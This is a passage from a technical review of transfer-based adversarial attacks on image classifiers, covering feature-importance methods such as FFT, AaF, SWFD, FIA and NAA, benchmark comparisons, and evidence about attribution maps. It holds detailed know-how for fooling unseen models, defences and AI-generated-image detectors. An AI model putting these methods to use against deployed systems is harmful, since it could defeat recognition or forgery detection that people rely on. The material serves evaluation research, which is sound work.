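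The perturbed features may be impossible to produce with any image within the perturbation budget. The further the first stage moves the features, the more the result depends on which mismatches remain after the pixel search.

### Aiming at a chosen label

Removing the evidence for the correct label is enough when any wrong label counts, but a targeted attack must also build up evidence for one particular wrong label. In the benchmark, BFA used as a targeted attack from ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on only 24.8% of images on ResNet-50 itself, and on an average of 4.3% across all thirteen models and defences.

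Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via feature space fine-tuning*, adapted the aggregate gradient to this task. Their method, FFT, starts from an adversarial image $x'$ that an ordinary targeted attack has already made, and improves it with a few more steps at a hidden layer. It needs two sets of weights. One comes from masked copies of $x'$ and the logit of the target label $t$. The other comes from masked copies of the clean image $x$ and the logit of the original label $y$. The attacker subtracts a share $\beta$ of the second from the first:

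$$\bar\Delta_k^{comb} = \bar\Delta_k(x', t) - \beta\, \bar\Delta_k(x, y)$$

The attacker then maximizes $\sum \bar\Delta_k^{comb} \odot f_k(x^{adv})$ within the perturbation budget. This is FIA's weighted sum with a second label added, except that FIA minimizes the sum.

The two sets need different images because a clean photograph of a dog contains little that a surrogate would classify as a teapot, so gradients of the teapot logit on that photograph may be a poor guide. The partly successful adversarial image already contains some evidence of a teapot.

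The usual value of $\beta$ is 0.2, so the original label has little effect on the combined weights. Suppose three features have target weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and original-label weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The combined weights are 0.8, 0.48 and −0.16. The attack still strengthens the second feature, even though it supports both labels. At $\beta = 1$ the weights would be 0.8, 0 and −0.8, and the second feature would not count towards the objective.

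Targeted attacks take far more steps than untargeted ones. Zeng and colleagues ran the ordinary attacks for 200 steps. When they used fine-tuning, they cut the ordinary attack to 160 steps and added 10 fine-tuning steps to keep running times comparable. All attacks used momentum, random resizing, shifted copies of the image and a perturbation budget of 16.

The table below gives the targeted success rate (the share of images that received the target label) with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The cross-entropy attack lowers the usual training loss for the target label, while the Logit attack raises the target logit directly.

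| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.9% | 44.9% | 30.5% |
| Cross-entropy with FFT | 9.0% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Logit | 9.1% | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Logit with FFT | 15.8% | 75.3% | 64.1% |

Fine-tuning (FFT) helps in every case, and it helps the weaker attack more. The starting attack still matters most, since the cross-entropy attack with FFT performs worse than the Logit attack without FFT.

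For that reason, Zeng and colleagues warn against treating FFT as a rival to attacks such as Logit. The benchmark still lists them side by side, with averages of 13.3% for FFT and 14.8% for Logit. Those averages include the surrogate, on which FFT scored 97.3% and Logit 57.2%. Without the surrogate, they are about 6% and 11%. These numbers contradict the benchmark's claim that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the final logits. Clean feature mixup, at 37.7%, does support that claim, but it uses no importance weights. It mixes the features of the adversarial image with those of randomly chosen clean images.

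### Averaging along the fine-tuning path

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) observed in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that during the last few steps of FFT, the image typically oscillates around the edge of a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes to the image make little difference to the loss. They proposed averaging the images along the optimization path to get one nearer the middle of that region. The idea comes from model training, where averaging several good sets of weights often gives a network that does better on new data.

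After five warm-up steps, their method, AaF, combines the ten images $x_0, \ldots, x_9$ that fine-tuning passes through:

$$x^{avg} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9} \gamma^{\,9-i}\, x_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{9} \gamma^{\,9-i}}$$

The published formula omits the denominator, without which the result is not an average. With the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.8, the last image gets 22% of the total weight and the first gets 3%. At $\gamma = 0$, only the last image has any weight, as in FFT. The average stays within the perturbation budget because each pixel lies between its lowest and highest values along the path.

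The main tests used Inception-v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet121 and VGG-16, with each as the surrogate for attacks on the other three. They also included the intermediate level attack (ILA), an older fine-tuning method without importance weights. ILA takes the difference between the features of the starting adversarial image and those of the clean image, and pushes further in that direction. These are averages over the twelve pairs of models:

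| Starting attack | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8% | 17.0% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Logit | 21.7% | 26.3% | 27.7% | 30.4% |

ILA alone achieves about three quarters of FFT's gain, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from simply continuing the attack in feature space. The aggregate gradients add a smaller amount.

AaF's lead over FFT is about as large as FFT's lead over ILA, or larger, but averaging may not account for all of it. AaF also replaces FFT's single-pixel masks with patches, as in RPA, and smooths the weights so that neighbouring neurons get similar values. The comparison changes all three at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

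Fine-tuning is less reliable when the starting images already transfer well. With a slightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet121 as the target, FFT lowered the success rate of four of the five starting attacks. For example, it lowered the Logit attack's rate from 78.6% to 76.0%, while AaF raised it only to 79.3%. AaF helped more on Inception-v3, a harder target, where it raised the Logit attack's rate from 26.1% to 34.2%.

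Zeng and colleagues also compared AaF with TTP, which trains a separate image-generating network for every target label. In a test with ten target labels, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, the Logit attack with AaF averaged 59.1% and TTP averaged 64.9%. With a budget of 8, the Logit attack with AaF did slightly better than TTP, averaging 30.6% against 29.5%. TTP's perturbations depend heavily on recognizable patterns of the target class, which probably require a larger budget.

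### Dropping strong features

FFT selects the features to push. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, do nearly the reverse and remove the strongest features from the surrogate during the attack. They noticed that targeted images that transfer poorly activate a few deep features very strongly. In an example from the last block of ResNet-18, the attacks that transferred better had flatter outputs, and the variance fell from 54.5 for the worst attack to 7.1 for the best.

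Their weighted feature drop scores whole channels. The score of channel $i$ is

$$W_i = r_i\, |m_i|, \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2)$$

where $m_i$ is the channel's mean activation and $r_i$ is a random factor close to 1. The attacker sets the highest-scoring channels to zero and also drops some of the others at random. Suppose five channels have means of 6, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, every random factor is 1, and the attacker keeps the lower half of the non-zero channels. The channels at 6 and 3 disappear, and the attack has to reach the target label through what remains. The random factors let channels with similar means change places from one step to the next.

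These weights contain no gradient or label information. A large $W_i$ means only that a channel is strong, whereas a large aggregate gradient means that strengthening a neuron would raise a particular logit. The objective is an ordinary classification loss for the target label, whose gradient supplies the direction of the attack. The drop keeps the attack from depending on a few channels.

The full method, SWFD, also uses an attention map of the clean image to find the region that best supports the original label, and enlarges that region to fill the frame. At each step, the attacker optimizes the perturbation jointly on the original image and a random crop of the enlarged region. A perturbation that produces the target label on both depends less on the details of one image.

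Xu and colleagues report these targeted success rates, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and up to 500 steps. SU is an earlier method that also optimizes over random crops.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.3% | 33.5% | 44.2% |
| Cross-entropy with SU | 4.2% | 52.5% | 61.5% |
| Cross-entropy with SWFD | 13.4% | 81.5% | 88.3% |
| Logit | 3.3% | 61.9% | 75.8% |
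| Logit with SU | 4.4% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Logit with SWFD | 14.0% | 82.7% | 83.3% |

Since SU already uses crops, SWFD's lead over it must come mostly from the feature drop and from choosing crops within the salient region. The lead takes time to appear because dropping the strongest channels slows the attack before it helps. Early in the attack, SWFD made the Logit attack worse on five of the eight targets, including VGG-16, where the attack scored 57.1% with SWFD and 65.7% without it.

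The Logit attack scores differently in the two groups' tests, so the final numbers for AaF and SWFD aren't directly comparable. The gains over each group's own Logit results allow a rough comparison. On Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and VGG-16, AaF added 9.6, 8.6 and 7.4 points, and SWFD added 10.7, 20.8 and 7.5. SWFD acts throughout a much longer attack, while AaF adds only a few steps at the end. Even so, SWFD does at least as well without computing which channels support the target label, while AaF computes this support for every neuron. SWFD's attention map uses the original label, but only to choose where to crop.

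### Beyond ordinary photographs

A hyperspectral image records dozens or hundreds of wavelength bands per pixel instead of three colours, which helps to identify crops, minerals or building materials from the air. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, attacked classifiers of such images with a weighted feature loss. Their weights come from variance, not gradients. Each channel's weight $W_c$ is its share of the total variance across channels, on the assumption that channels with a large spread matter most to the classification. With $X$ for the clean features and $A$ for the adversarial ones, the loss to maximize is

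$$\mathcal{L}_F = \sum_c W_c\, \frac{\sum_i (A_{c,i} - \lambda X_{c,i})^2}{\sum_i (|A_{c,i}| + |\lambda X_{c,i}| + o)}$$

where $o$ is a constant in the denominator and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The factor $\lambda$ gives the distance a direction, which NRDM's plain distance lacked. A clean activation of 5 has a reference value of 6. Lowering the activation to 4 widens the gap, while raising it to 6 closes the gap completely, so the attack starts by pushing it down. But the same rule pushes down every active neuron, including those that oppose the correct label. A small cross-entropy term, with a weight of 0.03, is the only part of the objective that uses the model's prediction.

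The attack also splits each image into blocks, both across the picture and across the wavelength bands, and transforms the blocks at random. On an aerial dataset of Houston, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the larger of two budgets, it lowered the average accuracy of four unseen networks from about 99% to 34%. MI-FGSM lowered it to 55%, and SIA, an existing attack that transforms blocks only across the picture and has no feature loss, lowered it to 37%. At the smaller budget, the accuracies were 79% for the attack, 92% for MI-FGSM and 83% for SIA. Most of the improvement over MI-FGSM therefore comes from transforming blocks, and the remaining 3 or 4 points come from splitting across the wavelength bands and the feature loss together.

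Also in 2025, researchers used feature weighting to attack detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. The principle is the same, but the weights measure how much each feature supports the "generated" classification. The features are probably different, because a detector has to rely on traces of how an image was made, regardless of what it shows. An attack that transfers between detectors therefore can't depend on shared features of objects.

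## How well these attacks transfer under common test conditions

Most of the success rates reported so far come from papers that introduce an attack, and each group chose its own surrogates, targets and methods for comparison. Two groups have since rerun FIA, NAA and many other attacks under shared conditions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, described in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, and Xiaosen Wang and colleagues ran the 2026 benchmark cited in earlier sections. FIA and NAA do well in some of these tests but no better than much simpler attacks in others.

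### The 2026 benchmark

In this benchmark, every attack discussed here generates its adversarial images on a ResNet-50. The benchmark takes 1,000 clean images from the competition set that the original FIA tests also used and resizes them to 224 by 224 pixels. The untargeted attacks use the usual budget and step settings. Attacks with a modified objective use MI-FGSM as their update rule unless they have their own.

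The adversarial images are then tested on thirteen models. One is ResNet-50 itself, and three are other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). Four are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention. The last five are defences: an adversarially trained model, the HGD denoiser, randomized smoothing, and NRP and DiffPure, which both try to remove the perturbation from an image before it is classified.

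Over all thirteen, NAA averages 40.5% and FIA about the same, just above MI-FGSM's 38.3% and far below the roughly 70% that BFA and P2FA reach. MEF, which searches for adversarial images in flat regions of the loss, averages 77.5%, the highest of the methods that only change how the gradient is computed. OPS, which computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations of the image, averages 91.2%.

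The averages by type of model show where the differences arise:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All twelve unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 50% | 23% | 32% | 33% |
| NAA | 84.7% | 53% | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 93% | 69% | 49% | 67% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 90% | 73% | 52% | 69% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 94% | 82% | 60% | 76% |
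| OPS | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 90% |

NAA fools its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, which lowers its average over the thirteen models. Excluding the surrogate from the average increases NAA's lead over MI-FGSM from about 2 points to almost 4. Most of that lead comes from the transformers. Against the defences, NAA has no overall advantage over MI-FGSM, and on NRP its success rate is 52.7%, compared with 58.5% for MI-FGSM.

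The feature attacks barely affect the adversarially trained model. NAA succeeds on 40.3% of images and BFA on 44.6%, but I-FGSM, which hardly transfers to anything in this benchmark, already reaches 39.7%. Most of these successes are probably images that the model gets wrong without any attack, since the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success. Success rates against randomized smoothing have a similar floor, at about 26%. Together, these two defences add about 5 points to even the weakest attack's average over the thirteen models.

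FIA and NAA performed much better against adversarially trained models in their own papers, but those models were older Inception-type networks, which evidently offer much weaker protection. The three recent robust models in TA-Bench resist attacks as well as the one in the 2026 benchmark. At half the usual budget, NAA lowered their average accuracy only to 94.8%, compared with 96.3% for I-FGSM.

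### TA-Bench

TA-Bench uses ten surrogates instead of one. Five are convolutional networks, from ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to the more recent ConvNeXt-B. Four are vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B), and the last is MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Adversarial examples made on each surrogate are tested on the other nine models. The main tests use 100 steps of size 1 and a perturbation budget of 8.

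Li and colleagues report the target models' accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten models classify correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and the figures don't have the floor that complicates the 2026 benchmark.

Each attack was run with two optimizers, plain I-FGSM and a strong one found by searching over combinations of earlier techniques. At each step, the strong optimizer adds random noise to the image, deletes a random half of the perturbation patch by patch, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it by up to three pixels. It also uses a variant of momentum. It computes the gradient on only one altered copy per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM.

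In the next table, "baseline" means the optimizer with the ordinary classification loss. The second column of results covers fifteen additional models that were not used to tune the attacks.

| Optimizer and attack | Nine targets, budget 8 | Fifteen further targets, budget 8 | Nine targets, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, baseline | 91.6% | 93.4% | 83.7% |
| Plain, FIA | 80.1% | 83.5% | 64.2% |
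| Plain, NAA | 72.7% | 79.3% | 44.7% |
| Strong, baseline | 42.4% | 52.7% | 22.7% |
| Strong, FIA | 54.1% | 62.9% | 36.6% |
| Strong, NAA | 42.6% | 53.5% | 22.9% |

With the plain optimizer, the importance weights improve transfer a lot. At a perturbation budget of 8, the baseline fools the nine target models on 8.4% of images, FIA on 20% and NAA on 27%. Attacking a hidden layer isn't enough by itself. Of the two older feature attacks, NRDM only matches the baseline's 8.4%, and FDA does worse at 5.3%.

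The strong optimizer removes this advantage. It lowers the baseline from 91.6% to 42.4%, a much bigger change than any objective makes under the plain optimizer. With the strong optimizer, NAA only matches the baseline, and FIA does 12 points worse than an attack with no feature weights.

### Why the strong optimizer helps FIA less

FIA's fixed weights may explain this. In an ordinary attack, the strong optimizer's random changes to the image make the whole pixel gradient vary from step to step, and momentum averages that variation over 100 steps. In FIA, the random changes affect only the part of the gradient from the layers below $k$. The part from the layers above is averaged over 30 masked copies of the clean image and then stays fixed.

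The layers that Li and colleagues chose fit this explanation. They tuned the layer for each surrogate and attack on 500 images kept apart from the test set. With the strong optimizer, the best layer was deeper in all twenty cases. On ViT-B, for example, FIA's best layer moved from the second block to the twelfth and last. A deeper layer leaves more of the network below it, where the optimizer's random changes still have an effect.

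On ResNet-50, FIA's best layer moved from stage 2 to stage 4, apparently the last of the network's four stages. After that stage, ResNet-50 only averages each channel over its $P$ positions and applies one linear layer, with a weight $v_{y,c}$ for class $y$ and channel $c$ and a constant $b_y$:

$$l(x, y) = \sum_c v_{y,c}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} f_4(x)_{c,p} + b_y, \qquad \frac{\partial\, l(x,y)}{\partial f_4(x)_{c,p}} = \frac{v_{y,c}}{P}$$

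The gradient on the right doesn't depend on the image. Every masked copy therefore gives the same weights, averaging them changes nothing, and minimizing FIA's weighted sum is the same as lowering the true-class logit. Tuning chose the one layer where FIA becomes an ordinary output attack. At that layer, FIA leaves 38.2%, compared with 35.7% for cross-entropy under the same optimizer.

If NAA also differentiates the logit, it should become the same attack at this layer. The two nearly match at a budget of 8, where NAA leaves 38.0%, but they are 3 points apart at 16, so they can't be identical. NAA may be using the gradient of a probability instead.

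Hidden-layer objectives can still improve on the results of a strong optimizer. ILA, which fine-tunes an image the strong optimizer has already made and uses no importance weights, leaves 17.7% at a budget of 16, compared with 22.7% for the baseline. The gain isn't dependable, since ILA and the baseline both leave 52.7% on the fifteen further targets at a budget of 8.

### How much depends on the surrogate

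NAA's tie with the strong baseline is an average over ten surrogates that behave very differently. The next table gives the accuracy left on the other nine models for seven of the surrogates, at the usual budget of 16:

| Surrogate | Plain: baseline | Plain: FIA | Plain: NAA | Strong: baseline | Strong: FIA | Strong: NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 15.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% |
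| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 48.3% | 44.4% | 25.9% | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 88.8% | 68.0% | 47.3% | 34.9% | 35.3% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 18.9% | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| ViT-B | 82.2% | 58.6% | 34.7% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| BEiT-B | 80.6% | 69.8% | 42.3% | 14.1% | 43.3% | 25.7% |
| Swin-B | 89.2% | 79.1% | 57.5% | 27.7% | 48.0% | 34.6% |

With the strong optimizer, NAA beats the baseline on seven of the ten surrogates. It gains 7 points on Inception-v3, where its developers did most of their testing. Large losses on BEiT-B and Swin-B cancel these gains in the average. FIA is worse than the strong baseline on all ten.

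Even the ranking of FIA and NAA depends on the test conditions. With the plain optimizer and a budget of 8, FIA is stronger than NAA on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. At a budget of 16, NAA is stronger on both, by 14 points on ResNet-50.

The results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate also show how much the original success rates depended on the choice of targets. Zhang and colleagues reported that, with this surrogate, NAA fooled normally trained targets 81.5% of the time and FIA 78.0%. In TA-Bench, at the same budget, the figures are about 53% and 32%. Two of the three original targets were Inception networks, while TA-Bench's nine targets include none, and five of the nine are transformers or MLP-Mixer. TA-Bench also uses I-FGSM instead of momentum, which may account for some of the drop.

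Li and colleagues conclude that vision transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks, but their results support this mainly for the strong optimizer. The fifteen further targets give the cleanest comparison because they are the same for every surrogate. With the plain optimizer, NAA leaves these targets with 74.5% accuracy when the surrogate is ResNet-50 and 76.6% when it is ViT-B, so the transformer is slightly worse. With the strong optimizer, the figures are 53.9% and 43.8%, so the transformer is better. Eight of the fifteen targets are transformers, which favours a transformer surrogate.

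The best surrogate also depends on the target model. Li and colleagues examined this using SGM, an attack that sends more of the gradient through a network's skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM cut VGG-19's accuracy to 2.7% but ViT-B's only to 48.3%. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it cut VGG-19's accuracy to 28.3% and that of BEiT-B, another transformer, to 15.6%. An older convolutional network is therefore still the better surrogate for attacking older convolutional networks.

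*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) argues that existing feature attacks can't take full advantage of a transformer's architecture when they attack through one. Its method, dSVA, trains an image generator to disrupt features from two transformers that learned without labels, one of which captures mainly global structure and the other local texture. Using both worked 13.7% better on average than using either alone. The losses of FIA and NAA on BEiT-B and Swin-B fit the paper's argument, but NAA does well on ViT-B, so the difficulty isn't common to all transformers.

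Retraining the surrogate can matter more than the architecture or the objective. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point away from the distribution of natural images of the class. In TA-Bench, at a budget of 16, plain I-FGSM on a DRA-tuned ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 13.4%, compared with 30.4% for NAA on an ordinary ResNet-50. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA has an average success rate of 86.4% and fools the adversarially trained model on 70.8% of images, far more than BFA.

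### Does the 2026 benchmark understate NAA?

The two retests overlap on one setting, a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16, and there they disagree about NAA. These are average success rates on normally trained models other than the surrogate:

| | I-FGSM | NAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 benchmark, seven targets | 20% | 40% |
| TA-Bench, nine targets | 23% | 70% |

I-FGSM does about equally well in both evaluations, so the target models seem about equally hard to fool, but NAA's score differs by 30 points. TA-Bench ran 100 steps instead of ten and tuned the choice of layer, and either change could have raised NAA's score.

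The number of steps probably isn't the whole explanation. In the supplement to *SMP-Attack*, NAA from ResNet-50 has a success rate of 75.9% against Inception-v4, but in the 2026 benchmark it fools the closely related Inception-v3 on only 38.2% of images. The benchmark gives each attack's settings, including the layer, only in its public code. A poorly chosen layer or a different version of ResNet-50 could produce a gap like this, and that would fit NAA's failure to fool the surrogate itself on 15% of images.

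The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that NAA is only slightly better than MI-FGSM. It is better evidence that BFA and P2FA are strong, because a bad setting is unlikely to make an attack look stronger than it is. Their measured lead over FIA and NAA may still be too large if those older attacks ran with unsuitable settings.

### Differences in images, models and files

Including images that the target model already gets wrong can change an attack's score considerably. Suppose the model misclassifies 20% of clean images, and an attack fools it on half of the rest. The attack's success rate is 60% over all images but 50% over the images the model originally got right. The 2026 benchmark uses the first measure, and TA-Bench uses the second.

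The target model's preprocessing can also weaken an attack, and the attacker doesn't know exactly what it will be. A deployed ResNet-50, for example, usually resizes an image to 256 by 256 and keeps only the central 224 by 224, which discards 23% of the area. According to Li and colleagues, the original FIA and NAA tests only resized images to the target's input size. When Li and colleagues restored each model's normal preprocessing, the targets' average accuracy under an I-FGSM attack from ResNet-50 rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, so about 12% fewer images fooled them.

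Saving an adversarial image can undo a little of the attack. Attack code works with decimal pixel values, while image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a pixel by 1.6 in seven steps and lowers it by 1.6 in three, the net change of 6.4 becomes 6 in a PNG file. JPEG compression changes the pixels further. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues found that several studies test the unsaved decimal version, and they recommend saving images in a standard format before testing.

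Two papers that name the same network may have tested different models. The software library torchvision has changed the weights it supplies for its ResNets, and the newer ones were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat harder to fool. The 2026 benchmark recommends the newer weights. Using them makes new results more realistic but harder to compare with those from 2021 and 2022.

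### Tuning and the number of gradients

Unlike ordinary attacks, FIA and NAA have a layer to tune. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tuned it on different images but against the same nine models they used in the main test, which a real attacker can't do. As a check, the main comparison comes out the same on the fifteen further targets, where both attacks beat the plain baseline, NAA is within a point of the strong baseline, and FIA is about 10 points below it. Since tuning could only have helped FIA and NAA, it can't explain why they lose their advantage under the strong optimizer.

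TA-Bench also keeps computation nearly equal. The baseline uses 100 gradients, and FIA and NAA presumably use 130, including 30 for the weights. In the usual ten-step test, the corresponding counts are 10 and 40. The 2026 benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, which varies widely. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each step with gradients from nearby images, averages 52.7% on that benchmark, well above NAA, but Li and colleagues count 20 gradients per step for it, or 200 in a ten-step attack.

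Some attacks in the benchmark resemble FIA or NAA but don't use a hidden layer. SIM averages gradients over darkened copies of the image, much like NAA, but at every step and with the ordinary loss. It averages 47.9%, about 7 points more than NAA. This comparison has the same two weaknesses, since SIM also computes several gradients per step and the benchmark may run NAA with poor settings. Li and colleagues tested three other attacks that average over altered images, controlling for the number of gradients, and found that simple averaging with the ordinary loss did better than all three.

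An attacker can use even more computation without changing the attack by combining the images from ten runs, as in *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024). One version varies the settings slightly between runs, with FIA's drop probability ranging from 0.255 to 0.300. The paper's title describes the improvement as free, which is fair if the attacker has already made the images while tuning. Otherwise, ten runs of FIA require computing 400 gradients.

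### What a fair comparison needs

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks only within a category, because an attacker can often combine methods from different ones. By that standard, OPS beating BFA means little, since the two might work better together. But comparisons within a category can't reveal whether a new objective still helps once the attacker uses good image transformations, and an objective that doesn't has little practical value. TA-Bench shows this problem with FIA. Each objective therefore needs two comparisons with the ordinary loss, one using a plain optimizer and one using a strong optimizer. Within each comparison, both losses should use the same optimizer and the same total number of gradients.

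The test should also use several surrogates, including at least one transformer, and report each one separately so that an average doesn't hide results like NAA's losses on Swin-B. The layer and other settings have to be chosen using images and models that are not used in the final test. The final targets should receive saved image files and apply their normal preprocessing, and their error rate on clean images should be reported next to the success rate.

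Neither retest does all of this. The 2026 benchmark includes the newest objectives but tests them from only one surrogate, without combining categories or equalizing gradients. TA-Bench comes closer, but it predates BFA and P2FA, which have the best results of any attacks built on feature importance. It remains unclear how much of their lead would remain with a strong optimizer.

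## Evidence that the weights find object features shared across models

Success rates alone don't explain why an attack transfers. Wang and colleagues argue that FIA transfers because its averaged gradients are "highly correlated to objects of interest" across models. Zhang and colleagues base NAA on the same idea, writing that different networks share their most critical features. They cite the papers that introduced NRDM and FDA for this claim instead of measuring it themselves.

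### Two separate claims

This explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that neurons with large weights respond to the object, not to its background or to noise. If so, the weights on a clean image should concentrate inside the object's outline. For example, if a dog covers 30% of a layer's positions and those positions hold 60% of the total absolute weight, they hold twice the weight expected from their area.

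The second claim is that the target relies on the same features as the surrogate. This is harder to test because a neuron in one network, such as Inception-v3, has no direct counterpart in another, such as VGG-16. Researchers therefore compare networks indirectly, by which image regions matter to each or by how much an attack changes each network's internal evidence for a class.

Showing that models rely on the same image regions is weaker evidence than showing that they rely on the same features. For example, one network might recognize a dog by the shape of its ears and another by the texture of the fur on them. Their maps of important regions would overlap almost completely, but an attack that disguised the shape could leave intact the texture that the second network relies on.

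### Attention maps

Both papers illustrate their explanation with attention maps. Wang and colleagues show an adversarial example, made on VGG-16 to fool Inception-v3, that moves both networks' attention from the object to unimportant regions. Zhang and colleagues show a similar change on one image and write that their attack finds the important features on a mouse rather than on a lake.

FIA's supplementary document has more maps, made with Grad-CAM for randomly chosen test images. Grad-CAM weights channels by their average gradients, as Wu and colleagues' attack does.

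However, an attack can shift such a map just by succeeding. Take ResNet-50, which ends by averaging each channel over $P$ positions and applying a linear layer with weights $v_{y,c}$ and constant $b_y$. At its last convolutional layer $L$, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map for the true label $y$ has this value at position $p$:

$$m_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_c v_{y,c}\, f_L(x)_{c,p}, \qquad \sum_p m_p = l(x,y) - b_y$$

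The map divides the true-class logit among the positions, so any attack that lowers the logit must lower the map's total. Plotting software usually rescales the map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour.

Suppose an image has four regions, and an attack removes most of the evidence on the dog:

| | Dog's head | Dog's body | Grass | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
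| Adversarial image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean image, rescaled | 100% | 50% | 17% | 0% | |
| Adversarial image, rescaled | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | |

The network's attention appears to have moved to the grass, but the evidence there hasn't changed. An attack that lowered the logit in any other way could produce the same picture.

Wang and colleagues' best reply is their comparison with other attacks. Those attacks shifted the surrogate's attention away from the object, but other networks still attended to it. FIA shifted attention away from the object on most targets, including adversarially trained ones. But with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA also fools the six other normally trained networks twice as often as MI-FGSM does, so the target usually still recognizes the object in a random MI-FGSM example. A fairer comparison would use only images on which both attacks fool the target.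 If attention leaves the object under both attacks, the attention maps provide no evidence beyond the success rates.

A map of the weights on the clean image avoids this problem because it is computed before any attack. Wang and colleagues show one for layer Conv3_3 of VGG-16, where the aggregate gradient looks cleaner than the raw gradient and concentrates more on the object. This is their most direct evidence for the first claim, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement over many images.

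Even an attribution map that highlights the object accurately may reveal little about which features support the label. *CASE* (2025) compared maps for the two classes a network ranked highest. On VGG, most attribution methods gave maps that overlapped by more than half. Some overlap is reasonable, since the two classes may be similar, such as two breeds of dog. But if a map hardly changes with the class, it mainly shows where the object is.

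### Do gradients mark the features a model uses?

Researchers have tested gradient-based attributions in several ways that don't depend on how the maps look. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes. One replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the attribution should change, because the altered network lacks what the original learned from the correct labels. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which produce sharp maps, failed the first check, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

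*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for later uses. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the first check to VGG-16 only as a complementary diagnostic, citing published criticism of the check.

Hooker and colleagues (2019) used a stricter test. They removed the pixels that a method ranked as most important, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy might fall simply because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. Many popular methods, including plain and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. The exceptions combined gradients from many noisy copies of the image by averaging their squares or taking their variance.

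Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared the pixels with the largest gradients to those with the smallest. Large gradients marked the pixels that distinguish the classes in adversarially trained networks, but often failed to do so in normally trained ones. They also built images from two blocks, one with a digit and one with an uninformative pattern, and found that the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both.

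These results give reason for caution about the first claim, but they concern the sizes of pixel gradients, while FIA and NAA use signed gradients at a hidden layer. The best evidence for the claim comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who found that gradient times activation predicted well how far the class score fell when they switched off a hidden channel. But in that test they didn't use a second network or check whether the important channels respond to the object.

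*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing an explanation with those from randomized networks, which could properly test the claim that the weights find object features. For FIA, a researcher could measure the share of importance weight that falls on the object in the trained surrogate and in 20 copies with randomized parameters. If the trained network had a higher share than all 20 copies, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048. This would be evidence that the weights don't fall on the object only because it has more edges and contrast than its background.

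### Do different models rely on the same regions?

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured how well attribution maps agree across architectures. They froze six pretrained networks, including two VGGs, a ResNet and a DenseNet, and trained a small model on top of each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. For each test image, they averaged the maps from ten training runs per network, then correlated the averages between networks.

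Attribution maps from the same architecture were usually stable across training runs, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. This counts against the second claim, because networks can perform similarly without having similar attributions.

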